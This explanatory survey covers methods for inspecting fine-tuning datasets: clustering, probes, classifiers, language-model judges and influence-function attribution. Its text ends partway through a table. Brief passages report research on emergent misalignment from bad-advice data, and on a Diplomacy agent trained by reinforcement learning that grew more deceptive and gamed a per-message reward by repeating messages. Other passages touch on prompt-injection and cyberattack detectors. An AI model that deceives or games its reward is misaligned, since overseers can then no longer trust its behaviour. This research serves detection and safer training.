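# Automated inspection of fine-tuning datasets, compared with reading them and with training-data attribution

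## Three ways to study a fine-tuning dataset

A fine-tuning dataset is a collection of examples on which developers train a language model further after pretraining. Pretraining teaches the model to continue all kinds of text, but a pretrained model often fails to follow instructions or answer questions. Fine-tuning turns it into an assistant. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual recipe as training first on demonstrations of good answers and then on comparisons between answers.

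Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses demonstrations. Each one is a prompt with one response, and training makes that response more likely. For example, the prompt might be "How long do I boil an egg?" and the response "Great question! Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one." A model trained on this may learn how long to boil an egg, but it may also learn to open with a compliment.

The comparisons are preference data: a prompt with two responses, one bearing the label "chosen" and the other "rejected". Suppose that someone asks whether thawed chicken can go back in the freezer. The chosen response is "Yes, if it thawed in the fridge", followed by four paragraphs on food safety. The rejected response is the same sentence without the paragraphs. A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct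 Preference Optimization*. For one pair, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y^{+}) - g(y^{-})\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_0(y \mid x)$$

The prompt is $x$, the chosen response is $y^{+}$ and the rejected one is $y^{-}$. The model being trained gives a response probability $p_\theta$, and a frozen reference copy, normally the model after SFT, gives it probability $p_0$. So $g(y)$ measures, on a log scale, how much more probable the response has become since DPO began. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to the reference. Each training step raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. The formula doesn't include the reason for the preference. Both answers about the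 chicken are correct, so the model can mainly learn about length from this pair.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose training data is public. The Olmo 3 Instruct models trained on 2,152,112 prompts for SFT and 259,922 for DPO. For many of the preference pairs, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen response and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one. Larger models write longer answers, and in a fifth of these pairs the chosen response was longer by 564 tokens (word pieces) or more. Models trained on such pairs often learn to write longer answers as well as better ones, so the team capped the difference at 100 tokens in the conversational part of the data. The team also found that a larger share of coding prompts in the preference data lowered scores on coding benchmarks, which would be hard to guess from reading the data.

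Fine-tuning can teach a model worse unintended behaviours than giving long answers. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 44 general questions about 45% of the time. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour emergent misalignment. It is one reason to inspect a dataset before training and decide, concept by concept, which behaviours the model may learn from it, as *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) proposes for preference data.

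### Reading

Reading an example shows what it says, and people still make many decisions about data this way. The Olmo 3 team decided early to cap prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, at 35% of their preference mix, and a footnote gives the reason: "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too."

Reading a random sample of a dataset can easily miss rare properties. If a share $p$ of the examples has some property, a random sample of $n$ examples misses it entirely with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a property in 0.1% of examples and a sample of 500, that is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.999$, or about 3,000 examples, which takes fifty hours to read at a minute each. In the Olmo 3 SFT data, 0.1% is about 2,150 examples. Someone who reads 500 examples without finding the property can conclude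 with 95% confidence only that it occurs in at most 0.6% of the dataset, which could still be nearly 13,000 examples. For the dataset's smallest source, a set of 69 hard-coded prompts, a 95% chance of seeing even one requires a random sample of more than 90,000.

Nor can a reader infer much from one sighting about prevalence, the share of examples that have the property. A single case in 3,000 examples is compatible with a prevalence anywhere from about one in 120,000 to one in 540. The reader may also miss the property, because one answer that opens with "Great question!" looks harmless and only the count across the dataset would raise concern.

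When Paulo and colleagues trained a model on a random 5% of their bad-advice data, roughly 295 examples, it became about as misaligned as it did when trained on the full set. Training on 1% did not produce as much misalignment. Those 295 examples were the only training data, so the result doesn't show what effect they would have among two million others.

### Inspection

Dataset inspection uses a program to describe what a dataset contains. The program goes through every example, or a sample far larger than anyone could read, to find what share of the dataset has property P or how datasets A and B differ. For the egg example, P might be "opens with a compliment", and A and B might be the chosen and rejected responses of a preference dataset. The program may be a trained classifier or a language model that scores each example against written instructions. It may also group similar texts. Covering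 every example removes the sampling problem, but the program makes mistakes of its own.

Many of these methods use a second language model to process the text. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) call it the "reader" model in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They feed it each document and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the text. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few entries from a large dictionary of features, then converts these numbers into properties labeled in words. They point out that one reader is enough, even for text that another model wrote, because they are studying the data.

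The drawback is that a reader model's description of a text is the same whichever model later trains on that text. By itself, the description carries no information about the model to be trained. A model that already opens every answer with a compliment, for example, has little left to learn about compliments from the egg example. Paulo and colleagues found that models from three families broadly agreed on which examples were harmful, but that the examples with the most effect differed between families and between sizes. Scores from one model helped somewhat in filtering another model's data, but less than the second model's own scores did. A description of the text alone could not have revealed those differences. Inferring "the model will flatter users" from "12% of the responses flatter the user" requires a further premise about how that particular model learns, and that premise needs its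 own evidence.

### Attribution

Training-data attribution starts from a model and one of its behaviours, and estimates how that behaviour would change if a given example had been left out of the training data or included twice. This requires expressing the behaviour as a number, such as the log-probability that the model opens its answer to a new prompt with a compliment.

Influence functions are the classic way to make the estimate. Frank Hampel developed them in robust statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled them up to language models of 52 billion parameters. The idea is to give example $z$ a tiny extra weight in training, work out which way the best parameters would shift, and read off what the shift does to the behaviour:

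$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

The symbols are easiest to take from the right.

- $L(z,\theta)$ is the model's loss on example $z$, a measure of how badly the parameters $\theta$ predict it. Its gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ points in the direction that makes the loss grow fastest, and the minus sign at the front turns that round, since training lowers the loss.
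- $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over the whole training set. It records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse shrinks the shift where the rest of the data pins the parameters down and enlarges it where the loss is nearly flat.
- $f(\theta)$ is the behaviour as a number, and $\nabla_\theta f$ shows which changes to the parameters would raise it.

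The product is a single number, which is positive if giving $z$ more weight would strengthen the behaviour. If the training set has $N$ examples, the predicted effect of removing $z$ is $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$.

The Hessian $H$ is hard to work with because it is so large. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) notes that for a layer with $d_{in}$ inputs and $d_{out}$ outputs, it has $(d_{in}d_{out})^2$ entries. With 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that is about 280 trillion numbers for one layer. Grosse and colleagues replace the Hessian with a closely related matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, whose curvature is never negative. They also add a small constant to each entry on its diagonal so that it can be inverted, a step called damping.

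EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) then approximates the new matrix. It treats the layers of the network as unrelated, which leaves one block per layer. Within each block, it treats the layer's inputs as statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs, so two much smaller matrices can replace the block. In the example above, each is 4,096 by 4,096. Finally, the eigenvalue correction keeps the directions implied by the two small matrices but remeasures the curvature along each one. Grosse and colleagues simplified further by treating the attention layers as fixed and computing influence only through the multilayer perceptrons, which hold most of the parameters. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses damped EK-FAC to study which training sentences a model learns grammar from.

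### Retraining as the true answer

The influence formula estimates how the model trained with $z$ differs from the model that training without $z$ would have produced. The direct way to observe that difference is to retrain without $z$. The formula instead extrapolates linearly from an infinitesimal change, and its classical derivation holds only at a unique minimum of the loss. Neural networks generally have no unique minimum, and developers usually stop training before reaching any minimum. Grosse and colleagues say that influence functions match retraining poorly in such networks. They say the formula better approximates the effect of fitting $z$ a little more closely while keeping the parameters and outputs near those of the trained model.

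*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) reports that attribution estimates that need less computation still often align poorly with the results of retraining. A newer method called MAGIC predicts the effect of removing data almost perfectly because it differentiates backwards through every step of the training run, but it needs a separate backward pass through the whole run for each prediction being explained. The paper's own methods share that computation across many predictions. They were tested on an image classifier and a language model of 92 million parameters, which is far smaller than the models that people fine-tune as assistants.

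Two training runs on identical data with different random seeds produce different models, and the effect of one example in two million would be too small to detect amid that variation. Researchers therefore use removal tests, in which they remove a group of examples selected by some method, retrain, and compare the result with removing equally many random examples. Paulo and colleagues did this with their career-advice dataset, using twelve training runs per condition. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the misalignment rate from 45%. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Every example in the dataset was bad advice, so researchers could not have distinguished the two groups by labeling examples as "harmful".

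The random control is easy to skip, but it can change the conclusion. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests a filter that uses forecasts of what a model would learn from each part of the data. On 1,000 rows of ordinary chat data, the filter did as well as or better than every main alternative, including deleting a random half of the data, on all four models. Results were mixed when the filter was compared with randomly deleting the same amount of data as it did.

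A successful removal test also supports only limited conclusions. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out that removing a document, reweighting it and replacing the whole mixture are different interventions, and that an estimate for one does not carry over to another. They add that an intervention can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. If a model flatters less after someone deletes the flattering examples, the cause may have been the flattery or something else those examples shared.

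### Methods near the line

Nothing prevents the reader model from being the very model that developers are about to train. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, study two methods of this kind. Both begin with a direction $v$ in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". The Vector Filter scores an example by how far its activations point along that direction, $v^{\top}a(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and training response $y$. Projection Difference subtracts what the model would have done anyway:

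$$v^{\top}\left[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\right]$$

where $y'$ is the model's own response to the same prompt before fine-tuning. With a direction for flattery, the egg example would score near zero for a model that flatters already.

These scores depend on the target model, unlike an independent reader's descriptions. Kowal and colleagues derive both scores by simplifying an influence formula and count them as attribution. But the simplifications drop the Hessian and the links through the parameters between a training example and a test prompt. The resulting scores measure alignment with the trait before fine-tuning and, as they acknowledge, do not account for the effect of removing or reweighting an example. In their timings, 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the Vector Filter and 142 seconds with Projection Difference, which has to generate the model's own response to every prompt. Influence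 functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the work on the Hessian. At those rates, the Olmo 3 SFT data would take about 34 hours, 3.5 days and 29 days, respectively.

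## Getting an overview with samples, clusters and summaries

A first look at an unfamiliar dataset has to work without a hypothesis, because the person inspecting it doesn't yet know which properties to count. It usually starts with plain tables and reading some of the examples. An embedding model then converts every example into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts have similar embeddings. A clustering algorithm groups the embeddings, and a language model names the groups. One well-documented version is Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which Anthropic built to study what people ask its Claude models. Clio was used on conversations rather than training data, but the same steps work for both.

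### Tables and samples

The first table needs no language model. For each source in the dataset, it gives the number of examples, the lengths of prompts and responses, the languages, the number of turns and the number of exact duplicates. Counting words takes only slightly more computation. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) lists the most common sequences of three to five words in several prompt datasets, along with the ten most common verbs and their usual objects. A similar count of how responses begin would show whether many of them open with "Great question!"

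Counting tokens as well as examples helps because SFT often averages the loss over response tokens, so a source with few but very long answers can shape the model more than its number of examples suggests. Length also matters when sampling. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes sampled the model's answers and kept one per conversation, which favours long conversations, and sometimes sampled conversations directly, which gives each the same weight.

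The next step is to read samples of the data. A random sample shows what typical examples look like. A stratified sample takes a fixed number from each source, language or length band, so that small groups are included. It gives wrong overall shares unless the inspector weights each group by its size. The 69 hard-coded prompts in the Olmo 3 SFT data are one row in a table of sources, and an inspector can read all of them in about an hour.

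### What to embed

Clustering the embeddings of the prompts groups the dataset by what users ask for, and so by the situations the model will learn from, while clustering those of the responses groups it by what the model will learn to write. Embedding each prompt and response together is simplest, but the longer part tends to dominate, and the two usually share a topic anyway. Clustering them separately and cross-tabulating the results is more informative, and could show, for example, that most of the refusals follow medical questions.

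For preference data, *Anatomy of Post-Training* combines prompt and response in two views. One starts from a group of prompts and shows which response properties the preference labels reward there. The other starts from a property and shows the response topics where the labels reward or penalise it most. This helps to separate sensible preferences from accidental ones. For example, four extra paragraphs may suit a question about thawed chicken, but if the labels also reward that much extra text after a request for a synonym, they are probably just rewarding length. The method recomputes each effect on two halves of the data and keeps it only if the sign agrees. That is a weak filter on its own, because an effect of zero would pass about half the time, but the method also ranks the effects by size.

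Embedding models have a maximum input length, and many cut off any text beyond it, so the embedding doesn't reflect a change of behaviour late in a long conversation. Splitting the text into pieces avoids this, but averaging the pieces' embeddings blurs the differences between them, and keeping the embeddings separate puts one example into several clusters.

Clio instead has a language model summarize each conversation in at most two sentences and embeds the summary. Reviewers compared 200 summaries with the conversations and found 96% accurate. Most of the inaccurate ones covered long conversations on several topics and left out some of the requests. Clio also instructs the model to omit proper nouns, to protect users' privacy. It is usually better to drop that rule when inspecting a training dataset, since a brand name that recurs in thousands of responses is worth finding.

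### Grouping the embeddings

The most common algorithm is k-means. The user picks a number of clusters $k$, and the algorithm looks for $k$ centres $c_1, \dots, c_k$ that make the following sum small:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j} \lVert v_i - c_j \rVert^2$$

Here $v_i$ is the embedding of text $i$ and $N$ is the number of texts. The algorithm assigns every text to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts' embeddings, and repeats these steps until the clusters barely change. It is fast, but it puts every text in a cluster, whether or not the text resembles the others there.

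Density-based methods such as HDBSCAN look for crowded regions surrounded by emptier space. They determine the number of clusters from the data and leave out isolated texts as noise, but the results depend on settings for the minimum cluster size and for how crowded a region must be. *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) searches for the values of both settings that score best on a measure of how well dense regions separate, then merges clusters whose labels are similar enough. It tests four similarity thresholds and uses 0.85 as a compromise between clean separation and a manageable number of clusters. This leaves 14 labels for posts from X and 22 for posts from Bluesky, and a language model then reassigns every post to one of them.

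Tamkin and colleagues mainly use k-means. In their experience, conversations vary continuously rather than forming separate groups, and k-means finds useful neighbourhoods in such data. If the same is true of fine-tuning datasets, as seems likely for chat data, no single value of $k$ is correct. A small $k$ gives an overview that someone can read in a few minutes, while a large one gives narrower clusters that are easier to name. Their cost estimate for a run on 100,000 conversations assumes clusters of about 100 conversations each, and the Olmo 3 SFT data would need more than 21,000 clusters of that size. Running several values of $k$ with different random starts is worthwhile, because groups that turn up each time deserve more trust.

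### Names and how to check them

A language model that sees only the texts inside a cluster tends to choose a name that would also fit neighbouring clusters. Clio therefore shows the model 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it, and asks for a name that distinguishes the two groups. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) picks the texts from inside the cluster near its centre, and also asks for criteria for what belongs in the cluster and what doesn't. Texts near the centre lead to a clear name, but a random selection better reflects the variety in the cluster.

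*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) clusters posts that carry moderation labels. It gives the model all the cluster descriptions for a label in one prompt, so that it can keep the names distinct. Human raters gave the names an average appropriateness score of 4.58 out of 5. They saw each name with a summary and up to ten posts from its cluster, which tests whether the name fits that cluster but not whether it would fit others equally well. For example, "Cooking questions" is an appropriate name for both a cluster about eggs and a cluster about bread.

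A stricter check hides the clusters and keeps only their descriptions. A language-model judge reads one text at a time and picks the description that fits best. For cluster $C_j$, the accuracy is the share of its texts that return to it:

$$a_j = \frac{\#\{x \in C_j : \text{the judge picks } j\}}{\#\,C_j}$$

The naming model should not have seen the texts before. With 64 clusters, *Closing the Gap* reports an accuracy of 56%, compared with 1.6% for guessing. So the descriptions carry a lot of information, but almost half the texts were assigned to the wrong cluster.

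An average like that can hide large differences between clusters. Jiang and colleagues made 50 clusters from prompts people had sent to chatbots on a public comparison site. Among the clusters they list, "Requests for jokes" kept 94% of its texts and a cluster of simple "Hello World" requests for Python code kept 6%. It is useful to check next where the lost texts went. If most went to one neighbour, the two clusters may belong together or need sharper names. If they scattered, the cluster probably has no common property, and its name describes a few members at best.

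The accuracy doesn't penalise a name for being too broad. The judge could assign nearly all the texts from a cluster named "General questions" to that cluster, but also assign it texts from all the others. Detecting this requires also computing what share of the texts the judge assigned to a cluster came from it.

### Building a hierarchy

Thousands of cluster names are too many to read through, so the next step is to group the clusters. Clio embeds their names and descriptions and sorts them into neighbourhoods of about 40, few enough to fit into one prompt. For each neighbourhood, a language model proposes broader categories. It then removes duplicates across neighbourhoods, assigns every cluster to the best category, and renames each category to fit the clusters assigned to it. The number of groups shrinks by the same factor at each level, so a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters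 at the bottom and 10 categories at the top has 100 categories in the middle.

This method is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for summarizing the individual conversations. At the same 2024 prices, processing the Olmo 3 SFT data would cost about $1,050 if its conversations were of similar length.

The Clio paper reports a test on 19,476 artificial conversations covering 20 known topics. Clio grouped the conversations into clusters, then matched the clusters to the known topics. This placed 94% of the conversations under the correct topic, compared with 84% for a second set about harmful subjects. The paper attributes some of the drop to overlap between topics and some to the model's tendency to avoid such material. That tendency matters for dataset inspection because harmful examples are often the ones an inspector most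 wants to find.

When Clio also had to generate the top categories, some were vague. It put many questions about geopolitics in a category for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. In a run on WildChat, it grouped a request about metaphysics with one about graphics-card use during fine-tuning, under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". Names that join unrelated activities with "and", or that contain the word "diverse", are a sign that the categories are too broad and that the reader should go down a level in the hierarchy.

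### When clusters follow topic

General-purpose embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about. An answer about eggs that opens with a compliment lies closer to other answers about eggs than to a flattering answer about taxes. Flattery could therefore occur in a tenth of the dataset without appearing in any cluster's name.

Jiang and colleagues found that embeddings can still group texts by topic when the model is told to represent something else. They clustered 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and got groups about money, about time and distance, and about counting objects. The topics were much the same when they used an embedding model that accepts instructions and told it to represent the reasoning style. Both kinds of embedding also produced topic clusters on an artificial set of news paragraphs that varied independently in topic, sentiment, time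 frame and writing style. *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering* (2026) reports a similar problem with the difficulty of requests. Its embedding clusters grouped questions that demand different abilities, and separating them required additional data from comparisons between models.

One sign of this problem is that the cluster names mention only subjects, never a manner of answering. Preference data allows a second check, which involves embedding the chosen and rejected responses separately and counting how often both responses in a pair land in the same cluster. If nearly all pairs share a cluster, the clusters contain almost no information about what the labels reward.

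The simplest remedy is to change the text that goes into the embedding. Clio summarizes each conversation by answering a question, and the choice of question determines which conversations are close together. Asking "How does the response treat the user?" instead of "What is the topic?" would give the flattering answers about eggs and taxes similar summaries. This works only for aspects that someone thought to ask about, and it needs another pass through the whole dataset. Clustering on selected sparse-autoencoder features is an alternative.

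### Rare material

Rare examples that share a distinctive topic may get their own cluster if $k$ is large enough. But k-means usually reduces its total distance more by splitting a big, varied group than by giving a few dozen texts their own centre. For clusters to average 69 examples, the size of the hard-coded set in the Olmo 3 SFT data, $k$ would have to be about 31,000. Tamkin and colleagues don't publish their values of $k$ because these could reveal how much coordinated abuse could occur before it formed a separate cluster.

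The naming step makes this worse. If one example in a thousand in a cluster has some property, a random sample of 50 includes one only about 5% of the time, and even then the naming model could reasonably ignore it. Clio also discards small clusters, again for privacy, and a dataset inspector should turn that setting off.

Large clusters with low name accuracy are worth clustering again on their own. It is also worth reading the texts farthest from each centre or, with a density-based method, those it left out as noise. To find out how much a pipeline misses, the inspector can plant a known number of unusual examples and count how many appear in the overview.

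Jiang and colleagues tested a method that skips clustering and has a language model read the texts directly. They planted patterns such as baseball rules written in slang and Croatian text full of emojis in a corpus of 10,000 texts, split it into ten batches, and asked the model for up to ten unexpected correlations in each. Each batch contained four patterns, so the model had 40 chances to find one. When each kind of planted text made up 0.2% of the corpus, about two texts per batch, the model found one of the 40. At 0.5% it found ten, and at 1% it found 19. The model received every text, so sampling did not cause these failures.

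### Summaries of summaries

Some training examples, such as records of an agent at work, can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and a label such as "negotiation" conveys little of what happened in them. A language model can instead write a fuller summary of each record, then summarize the summaries. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used this method to look for misuse by people whose Claude models operated a computer. Reviewers judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough. The second-layer summaries were harder to grade because they contain conclusions about overall patterns. Each one therefore cites particular interactions. When one indicated misuse, reviewers read both the cited cases and a random sample, since citations can make a pattern look more common than it is.

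Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to training data. They had used reinforcement learning to train a model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate, form alliances and break them. The model trained on its own games, and each update made the moves and messages from better-scoring games more likely. They wanted to know how its behaviour changed over 25 rounds of training.

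They took 36 games from each round, 900 in total, each about 50,000 tokens long. Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed each game into a timeline of about 10,000 tokens that included exact quotations of the messages sent. It then condensed each round's 36 timelines into one summary, also about 10,000 tokens long, which made the summary 1/180 the length of the original games. Claude Opus 4.5 read the summaries and proposed 14 hypotheses, for example that the agent became more deceptive, took more risks and turned increasingly against Germany.

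Three developers of the training environment rated these hypotheses together with others from sparse-autoencoder features, without knowing which were which. On average, they rated 90% of the summarizer's hypotheses helpful, compared with 85% of those from groups of related features and 63% of those from single features.

The order reversed when the researchers tested whether the hypotheses helped anyone recognise the change. Three language-model judges saw two 250-token passages, one from early and one from late in training, and had to pick the later one, with and without a hypothesis. Only 3 of the summarizer's 14 hypotheses significantly improved their accuracy, compared with 9 of 20 from single features and 26 of 29 from groups of features. In a similar test, 32 volunteers got just under half the pairs right without help. One of the summarizer's six hypotheses, about Germany, improved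 their accuracy, and the other five lowered it. Seven of the 12 hypotheses from features helped.

The test is somewhat biased against summaries. The agent may well have become less likely to be eliminated early, but a 250-token passage is too short to show this, and Yan and colleagues suspect that longer passages would have helped. The results for individual hypotheses are also imprecise, because the volunteers gave only about 15 responses for each. Still, the study gives good reason not to treat an expert's approval of a summary as evidence that the summary is correct.

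More worryingly, the summarizer's hypotheses left out one of the clearest changes in the data. As training went on, the agent increasingly posed as Napoleon, with royal titles and talk of empire. Knowing about this change raised the volunteers' accuracy by 35 percentage points. The summarizer may have missed it partly because the summaries covered whole games, including the environment's messages, while the feature analysis looked only at what the agent wrote. The summarizer's instructions also focused on strategies, mistakes and what separated good games from bad ones, and a manner of speaking fits none of these well.

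The agent had also learned to send the same message repeatedly, because the reward included a small bonus for every message. It then began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. The researchers found the duplicates using sparse-autoencoder features and confirmed them with a simple keyword search. A table of exact duplicates, made before any summarizing, could also have revealed them.

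## Counting examples that have a known property

An inspector may suspect from an overview of the dataset that many responses flatter the user, or may be worried from the start about a problem such as insecure code or help with dangerous requests. To count such examples, the inspector defines the property, labels a seed set, and trains or prompts a scorer to rate how strongly each example seems to have it. The inspector then flags and counts the examples that score above a threshold, which is set on labelled examples that were not used to build the scorer. Finally, the inspector corrects the count for the scorer's errors and reads some flagged and some unflagged examples. Much of the best-documented work applies this procedure to pretraining data, to keep a model from learning about some subject, but the steps are the same for fine-tuning data.

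### Definitions and seed labels

A definition has to settle the borderline cases before anyone labels them. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text from a pretraining corpus. Their definition includes anatomy, treatments and virology, and excludes cosmetic surgery, psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. Under this definition, the annotator judges a document by its subject rather than its vocabulary. A definition of flattery would have to specify whether thanking the user counts, and whether deserved praise for a poem does.

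In preference data, the property often belongs to the pair rather than to either response alone. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found pairs in the DPO data of OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the makers of Olmo 3, where the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Counting all compliant chosen responses would also include pairs where both responses comply, which don't train the model to prefer compliance over refusal.

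Seed labels can come from people, a language model, or both. Glarou and Jaggi had a language model label 50,000 random documents, taking the majority of five answers for each, and compared its labels with their own on 300 documents. The model's F1 score was 0.89. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged examples that have the property) and recall (the share of examples with the property that the scorer flags).

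$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A random seed set contains few positives when the property is rare, so inspectors often add positives from elsewhere, which may look different from the ones in the dataset. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted to filter out biology text that could help someone build a weapon, but their expert-labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers. They had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles so that the classifier would also recognise the subject on ordinary web pages. They kept all versions of a paper together in either the training or the test data, so that the test data wouldn't contain near-copies of training examples.

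### Keyword rules and small classifiers

A keyword rule needs the least compute of any scorer and runs without a graphics processor, and anyone can see why it flagged an example. But it matches words regardless of meaning or context, so a search for "Great question!" misses "What a thoughtful thing to ask" and flags a short story in which a character says "Great question!"

O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers and kept 6,178 of the terms. Their rule flagged any document containing at least two of these terms. On a test set of papers and web pages, the rule had 98% recall and 44% precision, which implies that it flagged about 69% of the documents it should have passed. On the pretraining data, it flagged only 8.4% of all documents. The rates differ because many of the test set's negatives were other biology papers or web pages that the rule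 had already flagged. A scorer's false-positive rate therefore depends on the dataset, so the inspector has to measure it on the dataset being inspected.

Recall can also be overestimated when it is measured on the examples used to build the filter. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a blocklist for texts that show AI in conflict with humans. The blocklist was meant to catch all 230 labelled examples while flagging less than 10% of the data. Because those examples guided the choice of words, catching all of them would be weak evidence that the blocklist also catches documents with other words.

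Small trained classifiers take context into account. O'Brien and colleagues passed flagged documents to a fine-tuned ModernBERT, a text classifier far smaller than typical language models. This second stage cut the flagged share of the data for the final phase of pretraining from 9.4% to 5.0%. Applying both stages to all the data, including creating the training labels, took less than 1% of the computation used to train the language model.

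A small classifier can do well if it uses models trained on the right kind of text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared ways to recognise medical words in context. They trained a pair of models, with 122 million parameters in total, on educational web pages. A classifier using this pair reached an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for the larger, general-purpose ModernBERT.

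Ready-made classifiers are riskier because someone else defined the property they detect. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two classifiers trained to detect prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input). One flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts but detected none of the openly harmful requests. The other detected 99.8% of malicious prompts but flagged 82.4% of harmless ones.

### Probes

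A probe is a simple classifier that works on the activations of a reader model instead of on the text. The reader has already done the hard work of interpreting the text, so the probe itself can be very small. The standard version averages the activations $a_j$ over the $n$ tokens of an example and takes a weighted sum:

$$s = w^{\top}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\right) + b$$

Logistic regression fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that labelled positives get high scores and negatives get low ones. The resulting classifier has nearly the same form as the Vector Filter, but its direction comes from labelled examples of the property.

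Probes can work with very few positive examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from one to ten positives. Using hundreds or thousands of negatives, rather than only as many negatives as positives, raised AUC by about 0.05 on average. AUC is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. For spam, adding one synthetic positive per real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Adding ten or twenty per real one made the probes worse, apparently because they began to detect the style of the model that wrote the synthetic examples. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, so probes may work less well on something like subtly insecure code.

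Averaging a probe's scores works poorly on long texts, because if ten tokens out of 10,000 contain the property, they make up only a thousandth of the average. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead solves this, but a long text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. One such probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Another probe, which took a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and used the highest result, missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. To detect a compliment at the start of a four-page answer, the inspector could also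 run the probe on only the first sentence.

In deployment, probes cost Google over 10,000 times less than a language-model classifier because the deployed model has already computed the activations. Someone inspecting a dataset has to run a model over it first to get them, although one pass can serve any number of probes. Xiao and Aranguri estimate that ranking 378,341 preference pairs along a direction in the activations costs $30, compared with $500 for a language-model judge. At those rates, ranking the Olmo 3 SFT data would cost about $170 with a direction or $2,800 with a judge if its examples were of similar length.

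### Language-model judges

A language-model judge scores each example against a written rubric. It needs no training data and can apply definitions that depend on the meaning of the whole example, such as whether a piece of code checks its input or whether praise is deserved.

Rosser and Lee searched a sample of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data for the sources of several habits, and published a complete judge prompt for one of them, telling users that their feelings are valid. The rubric runs from +5 for saying so explicitly, through 0 for neutral engagement, to −5 for sticking to the facts. They require the judge to quote relevant passages before giving a score, and warn it that most ordinary coding answers should get 0. These are useful features, but they also ask the judge to look for patterns that could reinforce the habit indirectly, such as deference to the user. The score is therefore a forecast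 of what training will do. An example can score high without telling anyone that their feelings are valid, so this rubric would be a poor one for counting examples that do.

Rosser and Lee refined the judge on 100 documents, treating a stronger model's labels as correct. A simple word search finds wording of this kind in about 0.2% of their documents. A random sample of 100 would contain no such documents about 82% of the time, so a sample of that size usually can't show whether a judge detects the wording.

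Another test used a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. Of the 6,000 examples that the judge ranked highest, 97.3% were financial advice, compared with 76.4% of the 6,000 that a probe ranked highest. The probe was trained on synthetic responses at the two ends of the rubric, which may explain part of the gap.

Kramár and colleagues compared probes and prompted models on the same cyberattack data:

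| Scorer | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 11.4% |
| Probe, highest ten-token stretch | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
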